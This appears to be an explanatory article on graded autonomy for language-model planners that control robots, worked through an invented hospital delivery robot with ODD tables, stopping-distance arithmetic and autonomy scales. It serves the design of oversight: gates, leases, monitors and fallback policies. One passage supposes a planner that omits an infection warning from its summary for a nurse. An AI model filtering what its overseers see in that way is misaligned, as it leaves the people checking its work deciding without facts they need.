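# Graded autonomy and fallback for AI planners that control machines

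## What it means to give an AI planner control of a machine

An AI planner is software that receives a goal, often in ordinary language, and turns it into a sequence of actions or waypoints for a machine such as a warehouse robot, a car or an excavator. Many recent planners are language models or vision-language models, which take in camera images as well as text. Graded autonomy means deciding how much the planner may do and under which conditions, so that its permission can be wide for one task and narrow for another. Fallback is what the machine does when the planner is no longer allowed to act.

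### Planner and controller

The planner acts on the machine through a controller, conventional software that converts a planned action into motor, brake or steering commands. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes this hierarchy as the dominant design for agents with a physical body: the model outputs skills such as "navigate", "pick" or "open", and classical or learned controllers execute them within safety limits. Designers can add feasibility checks between the two, such as whether the gripper can reach an object or the path would cause a collision, and the planner makes a new plan when events depart from the old one. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) arrives at the same split by starting from coding agents. At each turn the model reads the state of the world and issues a tool call, and a low-level controller behind the tool carries out the movement.

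Speed is one reason for the split. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (Tan, 2026) argues that in computer systems such as caches and schedulers, even a small neural network often takes longer to run than the operation it would improve. It concludes that slow reasoning should be used for rare decisions, and fast, simple code for frequent ones. The same applies to a machine that moves. A controller that corrects the machine's steering 50 times a second has 20 milliseconds for each correction, so a model that takes two seconds to answer would miss 100 of them.

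### An illustrative hospital robot

In an invented example with invented figures, a hospital delivery robot must bring supplies to three rooms, one of which may be closed. A language-model planner directs the robot and needs 2 s to produce a plan. The robot's top speed is 1.2 m/s, a brisk indoor walking pace. Its brakes take hold 0.3 s after a sensor detects an obstacle, then slow it at 1.0 m/s².

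Suppose the planner wrongly treats the closed room as open. If the planner only displays text on a screen, a nurse who reads it walks to the room, sees the sign on the door and turns back, losing a minute. If a robot executes the plan, it drives in, and deleting the plan afterwards does not undo that. If the room is closed because of an infection, the robot may then carry the infection on its tyres to the next room on its list.

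Each of the robot's movements in that story was acceptable driving. The robot kept to its speed and hit nobody, but the sequence of movements caused harm. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) argues that safety is for this reason a property of whole trajectories, and that checking outputs one at a time misses it. The paper studies conversation (small talk, autism therapy, de-escalation in schools) and finds that harm can build up over many turns there too. So the contrast between text and motion is a matter of degree. A wrong text answer can also hurt someone, but usually a person has to act on it first and has a chance to notice the mistake.

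The world also keeps moving while the model computes. At top speed the robot covers 1.2 × 2 = 2.4 m during one planning step. Its stopping distance, once the controller reacts, is

d = v·t + v²/(2a) = 1.2 × 0.3 + 1.2²/(2 × 1.0) = 0.36 + 0.72 = 1.08 m,

where v is the speed, t the reaction delay and a the braking rate. The whole stop takes 1.5 s, which is less time than the planner needs for a single plan. If the decision to brake had to wait for the planner, the robot would need 2.4 + 1.08 = 3.48 m, more than three times as far. To stop within 1.08 m by that route it would have to crawl along at about 0.43 m/s. Emergency braking therefore has to sit with the controller, and nobody should count on the planner to rescue a bad plan at the last moment.

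A faster model would reduce this problem, but plans could still go stale while the robot is moving. The robot takes 25 s to travel a 30 m corridor at top speed. In that time a cleaner can close a room, so a plan that was correct when the robot set off could be wrong by the time it arrives.

### The basic terms

A system's *operational design domain*, or ODD, is the set of stated conditions under which the whole system is meant to operate. The term comes from road vehicles. SAE International's standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), gives the example of a vehicle that may run only on one military base, only in daylight and at no more than 25 mph. All of the conditions must hold at once, so after dark that vehicle is outside its ODD even if it is still on the base. The hospital robot's ODD might be dry, level corridors on one floor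 with working wireless coverage.

*ODD exit* is the moment at which actual conditions stop meeting the ODD. A brief lapse need not count as an exit, so somebody has to decide how long a lapse can last before it does. J3016 gives the example of a highway system that requires clearly visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the system keeps driving by using its map and the vehicle ahead. When they later fade for longer, it calls for the driver. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) describes the ODD as a useful idea that needs a more general form to cover machines off the road, since a home varies in different ways from a road. Published taxonomies help with the wording of an ODD.

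The planner's *validated envelope* is narrower than the ODD and comprises the conditions and tasks for which engineers have tested a particular version of the planner. Suppose the robot's ODD includes the night shift, but the hospital has tested the planner only by day and only with three rooms or fewer. A five-room round at 3 a.m. is then inside the ODD but outside the validated envelope. If the supplier replaces the language model, the ODD still applies because the corridors have not changed, but the earlier tests do not cover the new planner.

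*Actuation authority* is permission for a planner's output to cause physical motion. A hospital robot's planner has this authority if its output "go to room 2" starts the robot's wheels, but not if the output is only displayed on a nurse's screen. The permission is separate from the planner's ability, so a hospital can withhold it from a very capable planner. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) lists decisions for which someone must hold this kind of authority: a robot approaching a worker on a factory floor, a vehicle making an unplanned manoeuvre, and a surgical robot changing the path of an incision.

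The *fallback policy* is the predefined behaviour that takes over when the planner loses authority. The delivery robot, for example, could drop its current plan, slow down, pull into the nearest wall bay, switch on a lamp and page a porter. The planner has no part in this behaviour. Engineers have to define it beforehand because detecting a problem does not determine how to respond. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a vehicle whose brakes have weakened. A monitoring program can detect the fault, but it cannot choose between braking earlier in future, stopping altogether and keeping to less hazardous conditions.

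A *minimal risk condition* (MRC) is the stable state that the fallback is meant to reach. For the robot, that is standing in the bay with its brakes on. J3016 defines it for road vehicles as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Where the vehicle stops depends on what has failed and on the surroundings. It may stop in its lane, move out of traffic before stopping, or return to its depot. The stopping place also matters indoors, because a robot that stops in front of a fire door may increase the danger.

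### Who performs the fallback: driving levels 3 and 4

J3016 is best known for its six levels of driving automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The April 2021 edition is still current. The British Standards Institution's catalogue lists the equivalent international text, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), as current but under review. A project page of the same title from DIN, the German standards body, shows a successor at the committee draft stage.

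Levels 3 and 4 differ in who handles the fallback, not in driving skill, though people often read the levels as a ladder of skill. This confusion is common enough that SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) lists a clearer distinction between the two first among the revision's changes. At both levels the system does all of the real-time driving within its ODD, including steering, braking, watching the road and responding to what happens there. When something fails or the ODD is about to end, a Level 3 system issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds so that a person who has been free to look away from the road can take over. That person either drives on or brings the car to an MRC. A Level 4 system has to reach an MRC by itself, even if everyone on board is asleep.

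Some Level 3 cars can pull over by themselves when there is a clear hard shoulder beside them, but J3016 still classifies them as Level 3 because they depend on the driver on roads without one. A Level 3 car on open roads in mixed traffic and bad weather needs much more technical ability than the driverless airport shuttles that have worked at Level 4 for decades, on closed tracks where almost nothing unexpected can reach them. The standard therefore treats the level numbers as names rather than a ranking, and counts a description of a system as complete only when it gives both the level and the operational design domain (ODD).

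The levels also describe how a system is meant to work. Under J3016, a driver who has fallen asleep in a Level 3 car is still the person responsible for the fallback. The level indicates who must take over but not whether that person will manage to, which is a serious gap in any arrangement that relies on a human fallback.

Who is responsible while a system drives can affect which systems manufacturers sell. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), the manufacturer is liable while a Level 3 system drives, and the German systems on sale worked, until recently, only in good weather, on approved motorways and at up to 60 km/h. BMW is dropping its system from this year's revised 7 Series, and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to do the same with the S-Class and EQS. Both firms are introducing advanced Level 2 systems, which manufacturers can offer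 more widely because the driver remains responsible throughout, so a higher level number does not necessarily mean a more useful system. Cost and weak demand also contributed to the move away from Level 3, so liability alone does not explain it.

### Four levels of authority for the planner

Who performs the fallback matters for the hospital robot just as it does for cars. The level numbers carry over less well, because J3016 covers road vehicles and excludes what it calls the strategic part of driving, which is deciding whether, when and where to travel and through which waypoints. A language-model planner makes exactly these decisions. A robot could navigate its corridors and perform its own fallback without human help, as a Level 4 car does on its roads, but its driving level would not specify whether the planner may choose which room to visit first or what to do about a closed door.

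The planner therefore needs a scale of its own, with four authority levels:

- *Advise*: the planner gives information, for example that room 2 appears to be closed.
- *Recommend*: the planner proposes a plan, such as delivering to rooms 1 and 3 and leaving room 2's supplies at the nurses' station, and a person carries it out.
- *Act with approval*: the robot executes the plan itself, after a person has agreed to it.
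- *Act*: the robot executes the plan without anyone approving each action.

One planner can have different levels of autonomy for different actions. The hospital might let it act freely in the corridors but require approval before the robot enters a patient's room, based on the harm a mistake could cause and the time a person would have to catch it. Even at the highest level, the planner may not change its own limits. It may choose the order of the rooms, but only the hospital may change the rule that keeps the robot out of closed ones. Tan draws the same distinction for software, between who executes a decision and who may revise the way it is made.

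### The order of the work

Engineers set up such an arrangement in a definite order because most steps depend on earlier ones. They first describe the conditions the robot is designed to operate in, called its operational design domain (ODD). Without a written ODD, nobody can say what a test has covered or when the robot has left those conditions. They then assign an authority level to each kind of action.

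Next they have to enforce it. Telling the planner in its prompt to stay out of closed rooms is not enough, because the model may fail to follow the instruction. Enforcement needs a *gate*, a component outside the planner that every action must pass before it reaches the controller. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) likewise puts oversight of execution in a layer separate from the agent's reasoning. The gate can grant permission as a *lease*, which covers one specified action, expires after a set time and can be revoked before then. A lease for "enter room 2" that expires after ten seconds gives some protection if a cleaner closes the room while the robot is still in the corridor.

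A *monitor* estimates whether the robot is still inside its ODD and the planner is still inside its validated envelope. If it estimates that either has left, the fallback policy takes over. Some designs do this with the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, trusted controller stands ready to replace a complex one. The robot may then need help from someone on the ward or a distant operator. The operator may give *remote assistance*, which J3016 defines as information or advice to a vehicle that still does its own driving. In some systems the operator can also drive the machine from a distance, which J3016 defines separately as *remote driving*.

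The last step is to test the whole arrangement, including fallback and handover, and to raise or lower the planner's authority based on the results. Each new planner version requires repeating this step. If a hospital lets its robot act alone based on last year's tests but has since accepted a new language model from the supplier, it has given actuation authority to a planner that nobody has tested.

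## Writing the operational design domain

The supplier of the hospital robot might say it works "in hospital corridors". A nurse would know what that means, but software cannot check it. The phrase does not specify whether the robot may operate in a corridor when the floor is wet, the lights are off or beds stand along one wall. To turn the phrase into an ODD, engineers have to split it into separate conditions and give the robot a way to measure each one.

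### From a phrase to a checkable condition

A checkable condition has five parts: an attribute, a permitted range, a sensor or record that supplies the value, a margin for measurement error, and a verdict for when the value is unknown. For the hospital robot (all its figures are again invented), one attribute is the clear width of the passage ahead. The robot is 0.60 m wide, and its engineers require a clear width of at least 0.90 m. A depth camera measures this width with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 2 cm.

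If the software accepted every reading of 0.90 m or more, a gap just under the limit would pass about half the time. Adding three standard deviations raises the required reading to

0.90 + 3 × 0.02 = 0.96 m,

and the same gap then passes about once in 740 readings. The margin also makes the robot refuse some safe gaps. At a gap of 0.95 m it would turn back about seven times in ten. Nor should the software keep measuring until one reading passes, because at ten independent readings a second it would accept the narrow gap after 74 s on average.

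*Automated vehicles* (2026) lists a lack of reliable sensor information as one way a road vehicle reaches or exceeds the limits of its ODD. On that reasoning, an unknown width counts as too narrow. The response can still differ between conditions. If the light sensor fails, the robot can slow down, but if the fire-alarm signal stops arriving, it should clear the corridor.

Other conditions have no practical sensor. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) framework for driver-automation integrated systems*, a 2020 thesis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lists unobservable conditions and wrong projections of future conditions as possible causes of ODD violations. The robot cannot easily measure whether a floor is dry, so its engineers could use the cleaning log instead and close a corridor for 20 minutes after each mopping. That condition is checkable, but the floor may still be wet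 when it is met, since nobody logs a spilled drink. Whoever writes the ODD should record this difference so that later readers do not treat the two conditions as equivalent.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose that the same estimate of the surroundings should always produce the same verdict, so that an investigator can reproduce a decision afterwards. The system accounts for uncertain measurements one step earlier, when it estimates the probability that it is outside its ODD and uses that estimate to choose its margins.

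### The road-vehicle taxonomies

Road-vehicle engineers have standardised much of the vocabulary. ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), still in its first edition, provides a hierarchy of attributes and a format for stating them. The hierarchy has three top-level groups. Scenery elements stay in place, like roads and traffic lights. Environmental conditions include weather, light and wireless connectivity. Dynamic elements are the traffic and the vehicle itself. In a hospital, doors and ramps would be scenery, and beds and visitors would be dynamic elements.

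The writer of an ODD must give an objective measurement for every attribute. Limits may depend on one another. In ISO's example, a vehicle may travel at 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. Limits may also include a duration, such as up to two minutes of heavy rain, so engineers can state how long a lapse can last before it counts as an exit from the ODD. The vehicle should forecast an approaching limit early enough to hand over to a person, head for a minimal risk condition or continue in a mode with lower performance.

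ISO distinguishes the ODD, the conditions a machine is designed to work in, from the *target operational domain*, the conditions in the place where it will be used. The *current operational domain* is the set of conditions around the machine at a given moment. If the hospital has a ramp and the robot's ODD covers only level floors, the ramp belongs to the target domain but not to the ODD. The hospital must then keep the robot off the ramp or buy a different robot. The hospital can survey its corridors, but it cannot work out the ODD by trying the robot in them. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, argues in its *AVSC Best Practice for Describing an Operational Design Domain* that third-party testing cannot reveal a vehicle's complete ODD, so the manufacturer has to state it.

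Broad attributes need particular care because, under ISO's rules, naming one includes everything beneath it. "Rainfall" covers a downpour unless the writer specifies, say, light rain of under 2.5 mm an hour. Similarly, an ODD that listed only "corridors" would include corridors with ramps, carpets and glass doors. The ISO standard also does not cover monitoring requirements, so an ODD in the correct format does not show that a vehicle will detect when it leaves that domain.

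Two companion documents help with writing an ODD. *PAS 1883:2025 Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025), from the British Standards Institution (BSI), is a guide to applying the ISO standard, with worked examples and added attributes for vehicle types and vulnerable road users. The 2020 edition was a taxonomy that contributed to the ISO standard, and BSI has since removed the parts that the ISO standard replaced. For machine-readable ODDs, ASAM (2025), a standards body for automotive simulation and testing, released OpenODD 1.0.0 in April 2025. It lets engineers write rules that include or exclude conditions, and store them in formats such as YAML, a structured text format, or a spreadsheet.

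A common format still leaves some ambiguity. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, blames unclear terms in earlier definitions for many misunderstandings and proposes formal definitions, but the hospital robot's engineers would still have to decide what counts as a corridor.

### Five dimensions for a language-model agent

A robot in a hospital also has to respect rules that have little to do with geometry or weather. Bensalem and colleagues therefore give the ODD five dimensions:

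- *Physical*: the layout, the obstacles and how things move.
- *Perceptual*: which sensors are available and how good the visibility is.
- *Contextual*: the time of day, how busy the place is and which areas have restricted access.
- *Governance*: who may authorise a task, and which zones a policy covers.
- *Social*: restricted roles and privacy, for example while a nurse is washing a patient.

The physical, perceptual and contextual dimensions follow the road taxonomies. Governance and social context are added because a robot may be able to drive down a crowded corridor at an hour when hospital policy forbids it.

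Their running example is a care robot told to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18. A clinical procedure is under way in room 15, so the system blocks that part of the plan and notifies the caregiver. The corridor to room 12 is badly lit but is still inside the ODD if the robot keeps below a lower speed limit. The rest of the plan can go ahead. An ODD check can therefore remove or restrict part of a plan without rejecting all of it.

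This is a position paper with an example, so it offers a useful checklist but no evidence that robots with such an ODD have fewer accidents. The authors also accept that the five dimensions can interact, though they check each one separately. At night, for example, a hospital ward is dimly lit, has fewer staff and is expected to be quiet. A team that tested dim light by day and the night timetable under full lighting would have covered both conditions without testing them together.

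### Limits on the planner

A language-model planner needs further limits, because its inputs and tools can change while the corridor stays the same. Bensalem and colleagues set some of these limits in an *autonomy envelope* alongside the ODD. The envelope specifies the level of autonomy, the permitted actions and tools, and how far the agent may proceed before the next checkpoint.

Instruction types come first because a language model accepts any sentence, whereas a conventional route program accepts only a list of room numbers. If a nurse tells the planner to "take the blood to whoever needs it most", it may produce a fluent plan that depends on a clinical judgement nobody has tested. The hospital can limit the planner to delivering listed items to named rooms and send other requests to a person.

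Each tool also adds to what the planner can do. Five tools allow 5⁶ = 15,625 sequences of six calls, and adding a sixth tool, such as one that opens doors, raises this to 6⁶ = 46,656. Many of these sequences would make no sense, but tests of the five-tool version cannot show which of the new ones are dangerous.

The operational design domain should also limit the model version, for a similar reason. When the model is replaced, Bensalem and colleagues would keep the rules around it but use fresh runs to estimate how likely the new model is to follow them. Even an unchanged model may produce different plans from identical instructions, because its output is partly random. Bensalem and colleagues use the term *generative drift* for when this randomness produces new kinds of plan, and *environmental drift* for when the surroundings move away from the tested conditions. A version check therefore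 detects a replacement but does not guarantee that the model will behave the same way from day to day.

Data latency, the age of the information behind a plan, is easy to overlook. Suppose the hospital allows information to be at most 5 s old when a movement begins. The planner needs 2 s to produce a plan, so its inputs may be at most 3 s old when planning starts. A robot at top speed would cover 6 m in those 5 s, enough to pass a door that had just closed. Since a room can also close while the robot is on its way, the robot needs to check the room's status again at the door.

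### When the planner stops and the robot continues

These limits define the planner's validated envelope. One reason to keep it smaller than the robot's ODD is the effort of testing. Three rooms can be visited in 3! = 6 orders, and a test team can try them all. Five rooms allow 5! = 120 orders, not counting variations such as closed doors or missing supplies. A program that always visits rooms in numerical order has only one order to test. The hospital could therefore approve that program for the five-room round at 3 a.m., even though the round is outside the planner's envelope. The planner would lose its authority for that round, and the robot would keep working under the fixed program.

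Published evidence gives a reason to expect such a gap. *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Sabir, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 42 transport systems built around models of this kind. Fourteen reached the review's highest grade of capability, at which feedback from the transport system changes a later decision. The evidence for 13 of those came from simulation, and the other had a controlled real-world evaluation. None had evidence from sustained routine use. None of the 42 provided substantial evidence about robustness and failures. The review was not designed to measure how common such systems are, and it does not cover hospital robots. Still, a supplier's demonstration of a planner may cover far more conditions than anyone has tested outside a simulator.

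### An ODD table for the hospital robot

The table combines the robot's ODD with the planner's validated envelope. Rows that begin with "Planner" limit only the planner. "Suspend the planner" means the fixed program takes over, and "end operation" means the robot starts its fallback policy and pulls into a wall bay.

| Condition | Permitted range | Source of the value | Margin | If outside the range | If unknown |
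|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Mapped, level corridors on one floor | Laser scan matched to the map | 0.3 m inside the map's edge | Block the route | End operation |
| Clear width | 0.90 m or more | Depth camera | 0.06 m | Block the route | Block the route |
| Floor | No mopping in the last 20 min | Cleaning log | 10 min | Block the corridor | Block the corridor |
| Light | 100 lux or more | Light sensor | 10 lux | Lower the speed limit to 0.6 m/s | Lower the speed limit to 0.6 m/s |
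| Fire alarm | Silent | Signal from the alarm panel every second | None | End operation | End operation after 5 s |
| Room status | Open, with no personal care under way | Ward system, checked again at the door | None | Block that room | Block that room |
| Planner: time of day | 07:00 to 19:00 | Clock | 5 min at each end | Suspend the planner | Suspend the planner |
| Planner: instruction | Delivery of listed items to one to three rooms | Order form that the nurse confirms | None | Suspend the planner | Suspend the planner |
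| Planner: software | Tested model, prompt and tools | Version identifiers | None | Suspend the planner | Suspend the planner |
| Planner: age of data | At most 5 s when a movement starts | Timestamps | 0.5 s | Discard the plan | Discard the plan |

Poor light only lowers the speed limit. The camera detects low obstacles from a shorter distance in dim light, but at 0.6 m/s the robot needs 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.6²/2 = 0.36 m to stop, a third of its stopping distance at top speed. A fire alarm ends operation because patients and beds will need the corridor, and a slow robot would still be in their way.

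The robot's ODD also required wireless coverage, but the table has no row for it. Losing the connection matters because the alarm signal and the room status stop arriving, and the "if unknown" column already covers both. A row for "working wireless" would be less precise, because the signal could be strong while the ward system was down.

### Shrinking the ODD when a sensor degrades

The table assumes that all of the robot's equipment works. Colwell's thesis, *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain* (University of Waterloo, 2018), proposes changing the ODD while the machine is running, according to what the equipment that still works can do. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020) describes the design. Health monitors report the state of the vehicle's components, and a manager program uses their reports to work out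 the current restrictions. Another program checks whether the vehicle is operating within those restrictions. A supervisor then selects a mode of operation, which may be an emergency manoeuvre.

Suppose dirt on the hospital robot's laser scanner cuts its reliable range to 1.0 m. To stop 0.2 m short of an obstacle, the robot has 0.8 m available, so its top speed v must satisfy

0.3v + v²/2 = 0.8,

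which gives v = 1.0 m/s. That is enough for a parked trolley. A person walking towards the robot at 1.2 m/s, however, covers another 1.56 m during the 1.3 s it takes to stop. The restricted ODD might therefore allow 1.0 m/s in a service corridor closed to people on foot, and nothing in the wards. If the scanner gets dirty while the robot is in a ward, the robot is outside its ODD at once, even though the ward has not changed.

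With this approach, a minor fault need not end every delivery, but faults can combine in many ways. Eight components that can each be healthy or degraded give 2⁸ = 256 combinations, and few teams would write a separate ODD for each. Bensalem and colleagues merge restrictions from different parts of their system by applying the lowest numerical limit and every forbidden zone. The same rule could merge the restrictions for different faults, but it would fail where two sensors back each other up. Losing either the camera or the laser might be acceptable while the other works, but losing both leaves the robot blind, and the restrictions for each single fault don't account for that.

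Colwell built the design as a proof of concept on the university's research vehicle, which shows that engineers can implement it but not how much safer it makes driving. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) summarises several ways later researchers have developed the idea. Koopman and colleagues divide an ODD into many small ones, such as driving on ice, each with suitable behaviour. Tonk and colleagues apply both ideas to remotely driven trains, and Rødseth and colleagues define an envelope for ships that includes the abilities of the human operators. Brettin and colleagues propose a separate ODD for remote driving. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) draws on other recent work to argue that designers should not treat a vehicle after a fault as simply operational or non-operational.

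### Can anyone list all the conditions?

The main objection to this approach is that nobody can list everything a robot may meet or that people may ask of it. Leahy and colleagues explain that designers cannot model aspects of the world they do not know about, and that a machine may change its surroundings. Bensalem and colleagues similarly argue that the possible failures of language-model agents are too open-ended to list in advance. ISO concedes that in practice no ODD will cover every attribute or event where a vehicle works.

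A partial reply is that an ODD lists what the designers permit, so they need not list everything else. This works well for attributes in the table. For example, the robot refuses a 0.7 m gap whether a bed or a ladder caused it. But the approach works less well for attributes that nobody thought to include. If a corridor has a new glass wall that the laser scanner cannot detect, the robot may pass every check in the table and still drive into the glass. ISO's rule about broad attributes makes this worse, because permitting a corridor also permits any of its features that the table doesn't mention.

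ISO addresses this by defining the boundary objectively and building in a fallback for when the vehicle crosses it. This limits the harm from conditions the designers expected outside the ODD, but the fallback starts only if something detects the exit. A glass wall that triggers no row in the table will not trigger the fallback. Statistical detection of unfamiliar inputs may catch some of these cases, but Bensalem and colleagues caution that an input can differ from a model's training data without showing whether the surroundings are inside the ODD.

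Designers can also narrow the task. *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* uses specific use cases to bound a set of operating conditions, as part of ensuring that a vehicle does not leave its ODD. The hospital robot's order form similarly replaces open-ended spoken requests with a few types of delivery. This is probably the best way to bound the instructions, because software can check a form completely. But it gives up much of the reason for using a language model, and it does not address unexpected events in the corridor.

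Bensalem and colleagues would like guarantees to weaken gradually, so that a small departure from the tested conditions causes only a small loss of assurance. Engineers can measure how far a speed or light level departs from those conditions. For instructions, they need to measure how far apart two meanings are, and Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that no suitable measure exists yet for language models. "Deliver to room 2" and "deliver to room 12" differ by one character but send the robot to different patients, while two differently worded sentences may ask for the same delivery.

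Engineers can add a row after each surprise, and ISO allows for this by making its attributes extensible and noting that the process of defining an ODD may repeat, but a row added afterwards doesn't protect the people affected by the first surprise. Leahy and colleagues also identify a problem that no list of conditions solves, which is that a machine needs to distinguish being outside its envelope from having a wrong description of that envelope. Suppose a robot skids in a corridor logged as dry. There may be a spill, or the floor may always have been too slippery for the braking rate the engineers assumed. In the second case the ODD is wrong, and every dry corridor in the hospital is suspect.

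## Deciding when the planner may advise, recommend or act

The ODD table sets where the robot may work and when the planner must stop, but not how much the planner may do within those limits. For example, at ten in the morning, in a dry, bright corridor with up-to-date information, the robot meets every condition in the table. The hospital still has to decide whether the planner may send the robot into a patient's room or only suggest this to a nurse. Several scales exist for such decisions, and they grade different things.

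### What the scales grade

The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report on remotely operated underwater machines, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. Its ten levels describe how a person and a computer share a single decision. The table lists the levels in the form that later authors usually repeat and matches each one to the nearest of the four authority levels.

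| Level | What the computer does | Nearest authority level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | None |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Advise |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Advise |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Recommend |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Act with approval |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Depends on whether anyone is watching |
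| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Act |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Act |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program decides to | Act |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | Act |

At level 6, the planner acts unless someone vetoes the action in time. For example, a robot might announce that it will enter room 2 in ten seconds unless someone presses "stop". If the nurse is busy in another room, the robot goes in even though the nurse has not agreed. Unless the hospital knows that someone is watching the screen, this kind of veto gives the planner the same authority as "act".

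The ten levels treat a task as one decision. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides it into four functions, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. The hospital could fully automate the gathering and analysis and still let a nurse choose which room comes next. This division also shows how a planner with little authority can have a lot of influence. If it summarises forty ward messages and omits the one about an infection in room 2, the nurse still chooses the next room, but without knowing about the infection.

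*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades an agent's autonomy by the role its user plays. It holds the model, tools and request constant and changes only that role. An *operator* makes the plans and calls on the agent for help. A *collaborator* shares the planning and can take over the agent's work. A *consultant* gives feedback while the agent leads. An *approver* responds only when the agent gets stuck or proposes a consequential action. An *observer* can only watch and press an emergency off-switch. The paper argues that developers choose the level, so even a very capable agent can be limited to helping an operator.

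This scale needs two changes before it suits a machine. Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI agent, but the hospital's approvals have to come from a person. Their approver also relies on the agent to recognise which actions are consequential, and they list how the agent could do this reliably as an open question.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) distinguishes checkpoints from escalations. A *checkpoint* is a pause at a fixed step, whatever the agent's confidence. An *escalation* is a pause the agent starts because it judges that it should not continue. The hospital knows in advance that a patient's doorway matters, so it should put a checkpoint there. Escalation can help with surprises, but only if the planner notices that it is confused.

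### Capability and permission

*Separating Capability from Permission*, by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026), argues that organisations should assess a system's capability and its authority separately, rather than assume that a more capable system should have more authority. Its framework gives each system a capability level from C1 to C5 and an allowed level from A1 to A5. At A2 the system gives advice and people carry out every action. At A3 it acts under supervision, and at A4 people set goals and limits beforehand but do not approve individual steps.

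A system's capability sets the highest level of autonomy it could have. Reviewers then decide whether the risk at that level is acceptable, and choose a lower level if it is not. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, where a person starts each small task and corrects the system's errors, the system should be redesigned before it is deployed.

Their main example of restraint is an assistant for oilfield engineers, who review about 20,000 unstructured field reports a year. The assistant can plan, query databases and run calculations, which puts it at C3 and would permit A3. The company holds it at A2 because nobody can check its conclusions against an outside record of the truth, correct interpretation often depends on an engineer's judgement, and a pump of the wrong size is hard to remove from a well.

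The company's other example, an agent that finds and repairs gaps in drilling data, is more capable (C4) and has more authority (A3). Its repairs are reversible, and people can compare them with the original data. It does not have A4 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt downstream data. In both cases, the company decided how far below the maximum to set the agent's authority based on the nature of its actions.

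These examples show that a company can apply the method, but not that the resulting levels are correct. Zheng and colleagues do not compare accident or error rates at different allowed levels and leave such evaluation to future work.

Their point that reviewers should rate the assembled system does apply directly to robots. Each part of the data agent is at C3, but the whole agent is rated C4 because of how the parts work together. Reviewers should also judge authority across the whole system. If the hospital's planner may only recommend, but a scheduling program accepts each recommendation automatically, the planner in effect has permission to act.

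Capability is hard to establish. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) had four leading general-purpose models drive a real Toyota Corolla around cones in a car park at low speed. The models received camera frames and commanded the steering and speed directly, and the car could keep moving while they computed. Each model had up to three attempts. GPT-6 Astra finished the course on its second, and no other attempt by any model got past halfway.

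That shows that a general-purpose model can do it, but gives little indication of how often one would. The attempts took place in one conversation, so later attempts could benefit from earlier failures. Ramabadran and colleagues also found that the format of the tool's output and the framing of the task together determined whether models would drive or refuse. A supplier may therefore change what the robot can do by rewording its prompt, even if the model stays the same.

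*AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) reaches the same conclusion from the organisation's perspective. The same language model can support an assistant that only reads records or an agent that changes them, so testing the model alone cannot justify either use. It also warns that an overall accuracy score can hide a small set of unacceptable errors. A hospital planner could get 99% of deliveries right, while the 1% it gets wrong are all deliveries to isolation rooms.

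### Five criteria and how they interact

The examples so far suggest five criteria for each type of action. None of them settles the level alone.

*Severity* is the worst harm that could plausibly result, rather than an average, because an average would hide serious harms among minor ones. A delivery to the wrong storeroom wastes ten minutes of a porter's time, while entry to an isolation room can infect the next patient.

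*Reversibility* is whether anyone can undo the action, and how difficult or expensive that would be. Safin and Balta stress that this depends on the action, not on who authorises it. A nurse's approval makes someone accountable for entering the isolation room, but it does not make an infection easier to undo. Designers can sometimes change the action to one that is easier to undo. In Safin and Balta's office example, an agent creates a pending case note, which an official can amend before submitting it. In the hospital, the robot could stop at the doorway and let a nurse take the supplies in.

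*Independent checking* means comparing the planner's output with information that the planner did not supply or use. Its value depends heavily on the word "independent". Suppose the planner wrongly treats a closed room as open once in 100 proposed entries. Software compares each proposal with the ward system, which misses 1 in 50 of these mistakes, and a nurse who looks at the door misses 1 in 5 of the remainder. If the three failures are independent, the robot wrongly enters a room once in

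100 × 50 × 5 = 25,000 proposals.

At 120 proposed entries a day, that is about once every seven months. If the nurse checks the ward system instead of the door, she only repeats the software's check, and the rate rises to once in 5,000 proposed entries, or every six weeks. If the planner's mistakes all come from the ward system, both checks fail together and the robot enters a closed room more than once a day.

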